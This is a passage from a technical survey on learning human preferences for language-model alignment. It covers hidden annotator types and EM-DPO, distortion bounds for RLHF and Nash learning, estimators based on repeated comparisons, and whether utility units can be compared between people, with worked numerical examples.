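$$\frac{c_{123}^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\pi)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

This ratio determines the shares, up to swapping the types' names. For the opposite camps, $c_{123}$ is zero, so each camp makes up half the population. All three covariances are 0.16, which gives $\Delta = 0.8$ for every question. Since the average is 0.5, one camp chooses the detailed reply 90% of the time and the other 10%. This calculation requires the types to differ on all three questions, but it doesn't assume a logistic link.

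Zhang and colleagues explain that Zhao and colleagues' proof for rankings uses the same kind of information. The proof divides the options into three groups, so each person's ranking provides three separate pieces of evidence about their type.

All this assumes that a person's errors are independent. Suppose instead that everyone is indifferent, but people repeat their previous choice 64% of the time and otherwise pick at random. Two successive answers then match 82% of the time, just as they do with the opposite camps. A third question helps tell the two cases apart, because all three answers match 73% of the time with the opposite camps and 67% of the time with the indifferent people. Other habits are harder to detect. Someone who always clicks the left-hand reply will look like someone who prefers detailed replies if the detailed reply is always on the left. Developers can prevent this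 by randomising the positions of the replies.

### How many answers per person are needed

As we have just seen, three answers per person are enough to identify the opposite camps. The abstract of the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues is therefore too broad when it states that binary comparisons can't identify hidden preferences "from finite user data and infinite users". Their proof uses these camps with only one comparison per user.

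The broad claim also fails when tastes follow an unknown continuous distribution instead of a few types. Suppose a person with taste $b$ compares two pairs whose feature differences are $x$ and $y$. Averaged over the population, the probability of choosing the first option both times is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(bx)\,\sigma(by)\big] = \frac14 + \frac{x+y}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \frac{xy}{16}\,\mathbb{E}[b^2] + \dots$$

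This includes the average of $b^2$, which can't be found from unlinked comparisons, and further terms give the averages of higher powers. So two linked comparisons per person can identify the distribution under the conditions given in the last section for three-way choices, if each person's errors are independent.

Chidambaram and colleagues are right that a third option helps when each person makes only one comparison. But a developer who already collects many comparisons from each annotator may only need to keep the column that identifies the annotator.

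### Sorting people into types with EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues' method, EM-DPO, combines the search for hidden types with direct preference optimization. It uses expectation–maximization (EM), a standard way to fit models with unobserved groups, to train $K$ language models, one for each type. It starts with $K$ copies of the same model, equal shares for the types, and a rough grouping of people, then repeats two steps.

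**Soft assignment.** For each person $i$, the method calculates the probability of belonging to each type, given all of that person's answers:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{s_k \prod_j P_k(\text{answer } j)}{\sum_{\ell} s_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{answer } j)}.$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that the current model for type $k$ gives to an answer. Suppose there are two equally common types, and someone has given three answers. One model gives these answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.336 and 0.090, so the person belongs to the first model's type with probability 0.79. The third answer doesn't affect this result, because both models give it the same probability.

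The refitting step sets each type's new share to the average of its $\gamma_{ik}$ over all people. It then trains each type's language model on everyone's comparisons, weighting each person's answers by their probability of belonging to that type. In the example, the three answers count with weight 0.79 for one model and 0.21 for the other.

Multiplying the probabilities in the first step relies on independent errors. The formula also assumes that the prompts people see are unrelated to their type.

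According to Chidambaram and colleagues, earlier methods by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) and Park and colleagues (2024) instead assign each person entirely to one group. Chakraborty and colleagues fit several reward models, then train a language model to maximise the lowest reward among the groups. When there are few answers per person, assigning people this way can exaggerate how much the groups disagree. In the example of the opposite camps, sorting people by a single answer makes each group appear unanimous, although the true agreement within each camp is 90%. Sorting by the majority of three answers per person gives 91%.

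EM-DPO can find different types depending on the initial grouping, which Chidambaram and colleagues choose with k-means, a simple clustering method. However, a better initial grouping can't solve an identification problem. With one comparison per person and camps with exactly opposite preferences, many sets of types fit the data equally well, so the result depends on the initial grouping and the details of the training.

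The developer also has to choose $K$. Chidambaram and colleagues recommend testing several values on detailed preference data from a small, diverse group of users. In their experiments, accuracy showed no clear trend as $K$ increased. The reward margin, which measures how strongly a model favours the preferred reply, peaked at four types or increased only slightly beyond that. They therefore used four types for both data sets, although one contained only three simulated personalities. So a developer can use this procedure to choose a workable number of models without finding the true number of types.

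### Results with simulated respondents

In the three-personality data set from the last section, each user made only one choice. The reward margins for the two opposed personalities were 0.12 and 0.13 with pairwise choices and 0.15 and 0.42 with three-way choices, compared with 0.98 and 1.23 when the true personalities were known. Chidambaram and colleagues didn't test several linked pairwise choices per user in this population, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would have worked as well as a third option.

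The other experiment did use linked pairwise answers. It simulated 1,500 training users from opinion polls in four countries, with 32 questions per user. Each user's answers followed the poll results for their country. For each country, the table shows how often the trained model with the highest reward margin there agreed with new answers.

| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
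| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Separate models for k-means groups | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| True countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO was more accurate than the single model for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Its average accuracy over the four countries was 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for the single model. Knowing the true countries raised the average only to 74.0%, so there was little to gain from finding the types.

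The reward margins increased more, from 0.61–1.19 with the single model to 0.85–1.62 with EM-DPO. They were even larger than when the true countries were known. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found further structure within the countries. But the simulation drew answers from the same distribution for everyone in a country, so there were no smaller groups to find. Margins can also grow simply because training has moved a model further from its starting point. Because the simulated answers were independent within each country, the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for real people, whose opinions on related questions are correlated.

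When a developer can't tell which type a new user belongs to, they have to combine the separate models into one. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by minimising the largest regret of any type, where regret is the reward a type loses by not having its own model. The largest regret was 1.73 on the opinion data, compared with 3.18 for a single model trained on everyone. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44 and 4.14. Minimising the largest regret assumes that one unit of reward means the same for every type.

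## Whether the option with the highest average utility can be found

In this section, we assume that a unit of utility means the same for everyone, that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that everyone has the same $\beta$. We leave the justification for the common scale to the next section. A developer who can offer only one reply might then want the one with the highest average utility in the population. Even under these assumptions, unlimited pairwise comparisons may not reveal which reply that is.

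### A mild majority and a strong minority

Let $\beta = 5$, so that someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks B only 0.7% of the time. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 0.4 and 40% prefer B by 1.0. A's average lead is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 1.0 = -0.16$, so B has the higher average utility. But people choose A more often:

$$p_{AB} = 0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-5) = 0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.007 = 0.531.$$

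Pooled answers identify the average of $\sigma(\beta v)$, where $v$ is a person's utility difference between A and B, but the developer wants the average of $v$. The logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides. A's supporters choose A 38 percentage points more often than they would by tossing a coin, and B's supporters choose B 49 points more often. B's supporters are the minority, and their preference is 2.5 times as strong, but it shifts the choice probability only 1.3 times as far.

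In a second population, everyone prefers A by about 0.025. Since $\sigma(0.125) = 0.531$, people again choose A 53.1% of the time. If each person answers once, the two populations produce identical data. Any method that picks B for the first population also picks B for the second, where A is better for everyone.

Noisier choices would help identify the option with the higher average utility. With $\beta = 1$, the utility differences stay within the nearly straight part of the curve, and the first population chooses A only 46.7% of the time, which ranks the options correctly. With no noise, A would win 60% of the time, and the answers would contain no information about how strongly anyone feels.

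Assuming that utility differences across the population are spread symmetrically around their average can also solve the problem, because the option that wins more than half the time then has the higher average utility. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) replace the usual training loss with a binary classification loss and prove that this recovers the right order under what they call mild assumptions. In their simulations, disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The 60–40 population violates symmetry, and the assumption can't be checked with only one answer per person.

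### How much average utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose by picking the wrong option. Suppose 60% of people value A at 0.4 and B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is then 0.24 for A and 0.40 for B, so the best available average is 1.67 times what a method that picks A achieves. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations, given unlimited data from people who each follow the Bradley–Terry model.

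If each person answers only once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\text{slope of } \sigma \text{ at } 0}{\text{average slope of } \sigma \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } \beta} = \frac{1/4}{(\sigma(\beta)-\frac12)/\beta} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. This is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, 2.53 for $\beta = 5$ and 5.00 for $\beta = 10$.

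The proof uses a population in which every pair of options ties. With $\beta = 5$, let 11.2% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special option at 0 and all the others at 0.05. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel, so the special option wins half its comparisons, and the other options tie with each other. The special option has an average utility of 0.112 and each of the others 0.044, a ratio of 2.52. Because every pair ties, the data don't show which option is special. A method choosing among 100 options can do no better than guess, and will nearly always choose one of the others.

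If each person answers several questions, a method could in principle look for patterns within that person's answers. Gölz and colleagues extend the bound to any method that rarely picks an option that loses to every other option by majority vote. These methods include Nash learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every rival, achieves the bound exactly. The proof is short. Write $U_x$ for the average utility of option $x$. Straight lines above and below the logistic curve give

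$$p_{xy} - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U_x - \big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,U_y .$$

When $x$ is drawn from the Nash policy and $y$ from the policy with the highest average utility, the Nash policy wins at least half of the comparisons, so the right-hand side can't be negative on average. Rearranging shows that the best policy's average utility is at most $D(\beta)$ times that of the Nash policy. The argument also works when a limit on the KL divergence keeps both policies close to a reference model, no matter how the developer chose the pairs.

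RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, it selects the option with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most $D(\beta)^2$ if the developer draws both options in a pair independently from the same distribution. They also give a population where the distortion exceeds $D(\beta)$. For $\beta = 5$, their formulas give the following distortions.

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
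|---|---|---|
| Any method, one answer per person | At least 2.53 | At least 2.53 |
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| RLHF | Between 3.48 and 6.42 | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

A distortion of 2.53 guarantees 39% of the highest possible average utility. Gölz and colleagues consider a person who picks the worst option over the best one 1% of the time, which implies $\beta = 4.6$ and a distortion of 2.34. They call this a quite reasonable guarantee for a worst case.

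An example shows how a KL limit can hurt RLHF. With $\beta = 5$, suppose 6.3% of people value reply $b$ at 1 and replies $a$ and $c$ at 0. The others value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0. The averages are 0.94 for $c$, 0.19 for $a$ and 0.06 for $b$. But $b$ beats $c$ 6.9% of the time, while $a$ beats $c$ only 4.8% of the time, because the small group almost always picks $b$ over $c$ and the large group rarely picks $a$ over $c$, even though it prefers $a$ to $b$. If $c$ appears in the data more than about 18 times as often as $a$ or $b$, the fitted reward is higher for $b$ than for $a$.

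This does no harm if the policy can write $c$. But if the reference model almost never writes $c$ and the KL limit prevents much change, RLHF chooses $b$ over $a$, even though $a$ has three times the average utility. With $\beta = 10$, the same construction makes the ratio 220, but it requires $c$ to appear about 3,100 times as often as the other replies, which is far from typical data. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the compared replies come from the reference model. They show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently. The question is still in dispute. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* cites a 2026 paper whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

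Distortion also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale, which comparisons can't determine. Suppose the majority in the first example values A at 1.0 and B at 0.6 instead of 0.4 and 0. Every choice probability stays the same, and B still leads by 0.16. But the averages are now 0.60 for A and 0.76 for B, so B's average is 1.27 times A's instead of 1.67 times.

### What information about annotators can add

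*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to aim for the average. The same choices are consistent with more than one set of rewards for each type. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards always rank the replies in the same order, whichever of these sets the developer uses. Maximising the lowest reward of any type fails because the result depends on the arbitrary constant in each type's rewards. Weighting everyone equally gives the average. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and they regard the choice as both social and technical.

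They then prove that, for any continuous link function, no method can always learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous answers. This is a worst-case result. But in the previous section's example, with two types and five options, the data generically identify both types and therefore the average.

Ordinary training can favour a reply that nobody likes much. In one example, with $\beta = 1$ and rewards that go beyond the 0-to-1 scale, there are three equally common types of reader. The first type values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second type values short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third type values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so they have the highest Borda score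 and training favours them.

Shirali and colleagues also tested how easily the choice of pairs changes the Borda order. They estimated the rewards of answer options in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, using groups of respondents with different political leanings. By changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons, while keeping the average rewards the same, they could change the Borda order in 306 questions and the top option in 136.

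Recording which answers came from the same person makes a partial correction possible. Write $z$ for a person's log odds of choosing A, $\bar z$ for its population average and $V$ for its variance. A standard approximation gives

$$p_{AB} \approx \sigma(\bar z) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar z)\,V .$$

DPO keeps only the first term, so it ignores disagreement. Shirali and colleagues add the second term and estimate $V$ from pairs of answers by the same person. They train a neural network on these pairs to predict how likely someone is to make any two choices, including the same choice twice. The more people differ, the higher the probability of making the same choice twice is relative to the square of the probability of making it once.

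A test of the correction used an artificial setting with 40 possible prompts, 40 possible replies and three types of user. DPO favoured replies in the middle of the range, while the best policy favoured replies towards two other points. The correction moved the policy towards those points, and it worked better when it was stronger than the theory suggests.

However, two linked answers from each person don't always determine which option has the higher average utility. Suppose that, in a second population, 46.2% prefer A by 1.0 and 53.8% prefer B by 0.37. In both this population and the original 60–40 one, people choose A 53.1% of the time, and about 47% would choose A both times if asked twice. Yet B's average is higher by 0.16 in the original population, and A's is higher by 0.26 in the second, so no correction based only on these frequencies can identify the better option in both. A third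 answer would distinguish the populations, because 41.0% would choose A three times in the original and 45.4% in the second.

With a label from every type for every pair, the developer can find the average exactly. Suppose there are $K$ equally common types and one representative of each answers independently. The probability that all of them choose A is the product of the individual probabilities, and likewise for B. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

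$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all choose A})}{\Pr(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma(\beta v_k)}{\sigma(-\beta v_k)} = e^{\beta(v_1+\dots+v_K)} .$$

The log odds among unanimous panels, divided by $\beta K$, equal the average utility difference. For the 60–40 population, a panel of five can have three people from the majority and two from the minority. Unanimous panels of this kind favour B by 54.6 to 1. The natural logarithm of 54.6 is 4, and dividing it by $\beta K = 25$ gives B's lead in average utility, 0.16.

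But only about one panel in 590 is unanimous, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss that trains the policy directly must ignore panels that disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabeling the data with the average. This uses all the answers but requires the developer to know everyone's type and to train and store more models.

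They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on chatbot replies relabelled by three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. The reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the true average reward after standard training, and 93.9% after training on unanimous labels. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To get a unanimous label for every pair, they redrew the simulated answers until the types agreed, so these results don't account for the extra answers that were discarded.

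### Asking the same person again

An analyst who does not know people's types can still learn each person's $v$ by asking that person the same question often enough, and can then average $v$ over people. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove that the number of repeats needed to rank options by average utility grows only as the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two options' averages. They assume that $\beta$ is known and that a person's repeated answers are independent.

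An obvious method needs far more repeats. The analyst estimates each person's utility difference by maximum likelihood, restricts the estimate to the range from −1 to 1, and averages across people. If a person's true difference is 1, chance errors can lower the estimate but can't raise it. The resulting bias shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of repeats, and adding people doesn't remove it. In the worst case, this method therefore needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats.

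Aiyer and Shao's better estimator uses harmonic numbers, $H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$, with $H_0 = 0$. If a person chooses A in $W$ out of $d$ answers, the estimate is

$$\hat v = \frac{H_W - H_{d-W}}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 5$, nine choices of A out of ten give $(2.83 - 1)/5 = 0.37$, and ten out of ten give 0.59, where the usual log odds would be infinite. The estimates for individuals are crude, but their averages are good because of a series for the log odds. If $p$ is the person's probability of choosing A, then

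$$v = \frac1\beta \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac1\beta\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k},$$

and the average of $\hat v$ over a person's possible answers is exactly the first $d$ terms of this series. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows. For the 60–40 population, the average estimate changes as follows:

| Answers per person | Estimated average lead of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 |
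| 2 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.016 |
| 10 | −0.004 |
| 20 | −0.040 |
| 50 | −0.095 |
| 200 | −0.150 |
| Unlimited | −0.160 |

Ten answers are enough to put B first, although the estimated size of its lead is still far from the true value. The second answer adds no information about the order, because $p^2-(1-p)^2$ equals $p-(1-p)$.

A randomised version of the method can need fewer answers on average. In the simplest form, the analyst draws a number $K$ at random for each person and asks the question $K$ times. If all $K$ answers favour A, the analyst records $1/(\beta K \Pr(K))$. If all favour B, the analyst records the same number with a minus sign, and if the answers are mixed, the analyst records zero. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the chance of drawing $K$ is $0.2 \times 0.8^{K-1}$. A single answer for A is then recorded as 5, and three in a row are recorded as 2.6. Both are impossible as utility differences,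 but dividing by $\Pr(K)$ weights every term of the series correctly, so the average is unbiased. Aiyer and Shao also give a version that caps the number of repeats but has a small bias.

They prove that no method can do with fewer than logarithmically many repeats. The probability of any pattern of $d$ answers is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $d$. Two populations with the same averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$ therefore give the same data. Because the log odds aren't a polynomial, these populations can still have opposite rankings, as the earlier pair did for $d = 2$. From their proof, no method can reliably rank options whose averages differ by less than

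$$\frac{2\,\tanh(\beta/4)^k}{\beta k},$$

where $k$ is the first odd number above $d$. With $\beta = 5$, a gap of 0.01 requires at least nine answers per person, and a gap of 0.001 at least 17.

### Simulated rankings

The experiments compare the methods with $\beta = 1$. In one artificial population with five language models, everyone initially prefers one model to another by only 0.015. People who disagree about the two models then gradually replace this population, while every model's average utility stays the same. In the end, 34% prefer the first model by 1.0 and 66% prefer the second by 0.49, so the model with the higher average utility wins only 49.9% of comparisons between them.

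Another population is based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models. Aiyer and Shao sorted prompts into 30 groups and estimated scores for five models in each. They adjusted the models' average scores so that neighbouring models differed by 0.005. They also reweighted the groups to make the obvious method err as much as possible, changing each group's weight by at most a factor of five. The table shows which numbers of answers to each question, among those they tried, were enough to rank the models correctly with unlimited people.

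| Population | Obvious method | Harmonic method | Randomised method, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, gap 0.015, moderate disagreement | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Artificial, gap 0.015, full disagreement | 512 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Artificial, gap 0.002, full disagreement | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Arena-based, actual mix of prompts | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Arena-based, most difficult mix | 96 | 4 | 1.8 |

With the actual mix of prompts, one answer was enough. The reversal appeared only when the mix was close to the one designed to cause it. But fitting one set of scores to each group of prompts removes disagreements between people within a group, which are the main concern here.

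Small gaps also require many people. With 32 repeats and the most difficult Arena-based mix, the harmonic method found the full ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 sampled questions and in 99.95% with a million, which would take 32 million answers. The capped randomised method succeeded in 9% and 64% at the same two sample sizes.

The choice of $\beta = 1$ also matters, because at that value even someone with the strongest possible preference picks the worse option 27% of the time. Aiyer and Shao's bound on the harmonic method's bias falls below 0.01 after 12 repeats when $\beta = 1$, but only after about 400 when $\beta = 5$. In the uncapped randomised method, the average number of repeats must exceed $1/(1-\sigma(\beta))$, which is 3.7 for $\beta = 1$ and 149 for $\beta = 5$. The logarithmic growth in $1/\Delta$ still holds, but these methods need many more repeats for decisive people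 than these experiments used.

### Collecting repeats in practice

Existing data contain almost none of the necessary repeated answers from the same person. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes on the website. Aiyer and Shao count 90,000 users who cast them, an average of 2.7 votes each, and a user's votes can be on different prompts and different pairs of models. The total had passed 3 million by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), but adding voters doesn't supply repeated answers.

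Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry model to its votes, so Gölz and colleagues apply their results for RLHF to its leaderboard. With $\beta = 5$, another model on the list could in the worst case give users 3.48 times the average utility of the top model. They are also concerned that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the loss in average utility has no upper limit under some ways of choosing pairs.

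Arena couldn't get a second blind vote by asking a visitor to compare the same two answers again. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors write a prompt, see two anonymous answers and learn the models' names after voting.

Even without this problem, people may remember what they chose and repeat it to be consistent. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a person's answers to a repeated question can be perfectly correlated, so that extra answers add no information. If everyone in the 60–40 population gave their first answer ten times, the harmonic method would put A ahead by 0.037 instead of putting B ahead. Even if people forget their earlier answers, their new ones may not be independent, because the noise in a choice may come from something the analyst didn't record, such as the person's reason for asking, that stays the same each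 time.

The order of a person's answers can partly test whether the answers are independent and the person's preferences are stable. If both hold, the sequences A–A–B, A–B–A and B–A–A are equally likely for each person, and equally common when people are pooled. A tendency to repeat the previous answer makes A–B–A rarer than the other two. But someone who always repeats their first answer produces none of these sequences, so they look like someone who chooses without noise.

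Developers could leave weeks between repeats, or replace the repeats with new pairs of replies that differ in the same way. New pairs make it harder for people to copy their earlier answers, but the calculation then works only if each person's utility difference is the same for every pair in the set.

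## Whether utility units can be compared between people

In the last section, we assumed that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose Ana and Ben have each compared replies A and B so often that the analyst knows their choice probabilities exactly. Ana picks A 88% of the time, so her log odds are 2 in favour of A. Ben picks B 73% of the time, so his are 1 in favour of B.

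A person's log odds depend only on the product of their $\beta$ and their utility difference, so someone with strong feelings and a lot of noise can answer exactly like someone with mild feelings and little noise. The table shows the effect of multiplying both Ben's utilities and his noise by 4.

| | Ben's $\beta$ is 1 | Ben's $\beta$ is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana picks A | 88% | 88% |
| Ben picks B | 73% | 73% |
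| Ana's gain from A | 2 | 2 |
| Ben's gain from B | 1 | 4 |
| Average lead of A | 0.5 | −1 |

The option with the higher average utility changes from A to B, but every choice probability stays the same. Asking Ana and Ben more questions of this kind wouldn't help.

### Who gets more weight when everyone shares one β

Write $v_i$ for person $i$'s utility difference and $\beta_i$ for the inverse of their noise scale. An analyst who divides everyone's log odds by the same $\beta$ and averages over $n$ people gets

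$$\frac1n\sum_i \frac{\beta_i v_i}{\beta} = \frac1n\sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\beta}\,v_i ,$$

so each person counts in proportion to $\beta_i$. If two people feel equally strongly but one answers more consistently, the consistent one has more influence.

The same thing happens when the analyst pools the answers first. Suppose 40% of annotators are careful, with $\beta_i = 2$, and prefer A by 1 unit of utility. The other 60% are hurried, with $\beta_i = 0.5$, and prefer B by 1 unit. B's average utility is 0.2 higher, but A wins $0.4 \times 0.881 + 0.6 \times 0.378 = 57.9\%$ of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit with $\beta = 1$ estimates A's utility as 0.32 higher than B's.

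The extra weight is reasonable when everyone is answering the same factual question, such as which of two replies contains an error, because careful people provide more information. It is harder to defend when the question is about taste. But the same data fit a population in which everyone has $\beta_i = 1$, the 40% prefer A by 2, and the 60% prefer B by 0.5. A is then better on average by 0.5, so the fit ranks the replies correctly.

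### How much consistency varies

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice give the same answer about 75–85% of the time on average. Suppose one person repeats 75% of their answers and another repeats 85%, and each person finds all the questions equally hard. The log odds of choosing the preferred option are then 1.76 for the first person and 2.42 for the second, so a shared $\beta$ makes the second person's utility differences look 37% larger.

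Consistency also varies with people's abilities and education. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, mention a 2006 finding by Fang and colleagues that people's ability to choose among insurance options varies with their cognitive ability. In a 2014 experiment with Dutch adults, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues found that better-educated people's choices came closer to fitting a single utility function. If annotators differ in the same way, a developer who uses a shared $\beta$ may unintentionally give more weight to the tastes of better-educated annotators.

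How much differences in noise matter also depends on the task. Fiebig and colleagues compared ten sets of survey data to see how much of the improvement in fit from modelling differences between people came from a factor they interpret as noise. The share was far larger for medical decisions and mobile phones than for pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. They suggest that noise differs more between people when the options are complex, but call this hypothesis preliminary.

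None of this evidence measures noise separately from strength of preference. Someone who hardly cares which option they get will also change their answer often, even if they read every question carefully.

### Attempts to separate noise from taste

Market researchers met this problem when comparing surveys. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, warn that logit models fitted to two data sets will give coefficients of different sizes if the noise differs, even when the tastes are identical. They propose a test that separates differences in scale from differences in tastes.

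Suppose one survey of commuters gives weights of −0.10 per minute of travel time and −0.20 per krone of cost, and another gives −0.20 and −0.40. In both surveys, a minute is worth half a krone, so the relative tastes are the same. The second group may have half as much noise in its choices, or it may care twice as much about both time and money.

Fiebig and colleagues apply the same idea to individuals. Their model multiplies all of a person's average weights by a random factor, which they call scale, and includes further random terms that let relative tastes vary. Models with this factor did better than the standard model with normally distributed weights in all ten data sets, on two criteria that penalise extra parameters. They also better described people who decided almost entirely on one attribute and people whose choices looked random.

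Fiebig and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data based on a survey about cervical screening. The parameter for differences in scale had a true value of 0.890, and the average estimate was 0.891. Because the simulated data came from the same model, the test couldn't show whether the scale factor represents noise in real people. They also state that differences in scale are observationally equivalent to multiplying all of a person's utility weights by the same number.

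Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that such models fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions of tastes. They use 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between routes that differed in time and cost. The table shows each model's log-likelihood, where a number closer to zero means a better fit.

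| Distribution of weights on time and cost | Without a random scale | With a random scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, uncorrelated | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 |

With normal weights, adding a random scale improves the fit by about 300 points. This gain could come from a more flexible distribution of weights rather than from differences in noise between people, because multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal scale produces a new, more flexible shape. In the last two rows the weights are lognormal, and the product of two lognormal variables is still lognormal, so the scale adds no new shape.

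In the third row, the random scale makes the two weights correlated, which improves the fit by 136 points. Letting the weights correlate without a random scale improves it by the same amount. Adding a random scale to that model improves the fit by less than 3 more points, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error because the two models are equivalent.

*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) extends the argument to other models of this kind. In one example, buyers of efficient appliances who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans. This may be because some buyers like any kind of financial help, or because some buyers' choices are less noisy, which makes their weights on both rebates and loans larger. A correlation of 0.3 between the weights combines all such causes, and the data can't show how much is due to each. A commuter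 whose choices look noisy may be choosing consistently by something that isn't in the model, such as the scenery.

Hess and Rose accept that people may differ in noise and recommend explaining the differences with other information, such as a measure of how engaged people were with the survey. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe models in which the noise depends on characteristics of the person or the task, which work if the groups being compared have the same underlying tastes. For example, an analyst could ask the same people the same questions with and without time pressure. If their tastes stay the same, the change in each person's log odds shows how much noisier time pressure made their choices. This compares Ana only with herself, so it doesn't show whether her noise without time pressure is the same as Ben's. An analyst can compare the two with the response-time model from an earlier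 section, but only by assuming that the random fluctuations in evidence are equally strong in both people.

### What choices between lotteries add

Choices between lotteries can determine the relative sizes of one person's utility differences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences satisfy four axioms, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. The most disputed axiom, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which of the two the person prefers.

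To measure such a utility function, we can set the utility of \$0 to 0 and of \$100 to 1. If Ana is indifferent between \$50 for certain and a 70% chance of \$100, her utility for \$50 is 0.7. The first \$50 therefore adds 0.7 and the second adds 0.3.

Chen and Liu extend this method to noisy choices by adding Gumbel noise with scale $s$ to the expected utility of each lottery. The log odds of choosing lottery $W$ over lottery $Y$ are then

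$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u(W)] - \mathbb{E}[u(Y)]}{s}.$$

Suppose Ana chooses the certain \$50 half the time against a 70% chance of \$100, and 73% of the time against a 50% chance. The first result gives $u(\$50) = 0.7$. The second gives $(0.7 - 0.5)/s = 1$, so $s = 0.2$.

With more amounts and lotteries, Chen and Liu estimate the whole utility function and the noise together by maximum likelihood. They assume that utility never falls as the amount of money rises, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and that the function's slope never exceeds a preset limit. The lotteries must also vary enough to distinguish the utilities of all the amounts. If no such function gives the chosen lotteries higher utility, on balance, than the rejected ones, the estimated noise is infinite. If some such function gives the chosen lottery higher utility in every comparison, the estimated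 noise falls to the lowest value the analyst allows.

The method can assign separate values to utility and noise only because it fixes the utility difference between \$0 and \$100 at 1. Chen and Liu acknowledge that choices identify only $u/s$. Suppose Ben also chooses the certain \$50 half the time against the 70% chance, but 88% of the time against the 50% chance. His utility for \$50 is again 0.7, and his $s$ is 0.1. He may have half as much noise as Ana, or he may care twice as much about getting \$100.

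Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are cardinal, meaning that ratios of utility differences are meaningful for one person, but each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. As *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains, these utilities give no meaning to the claim that Alice's utility difference between coffee and tea is twice Bob's between beer and vodka.

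### Conventions for a common unit

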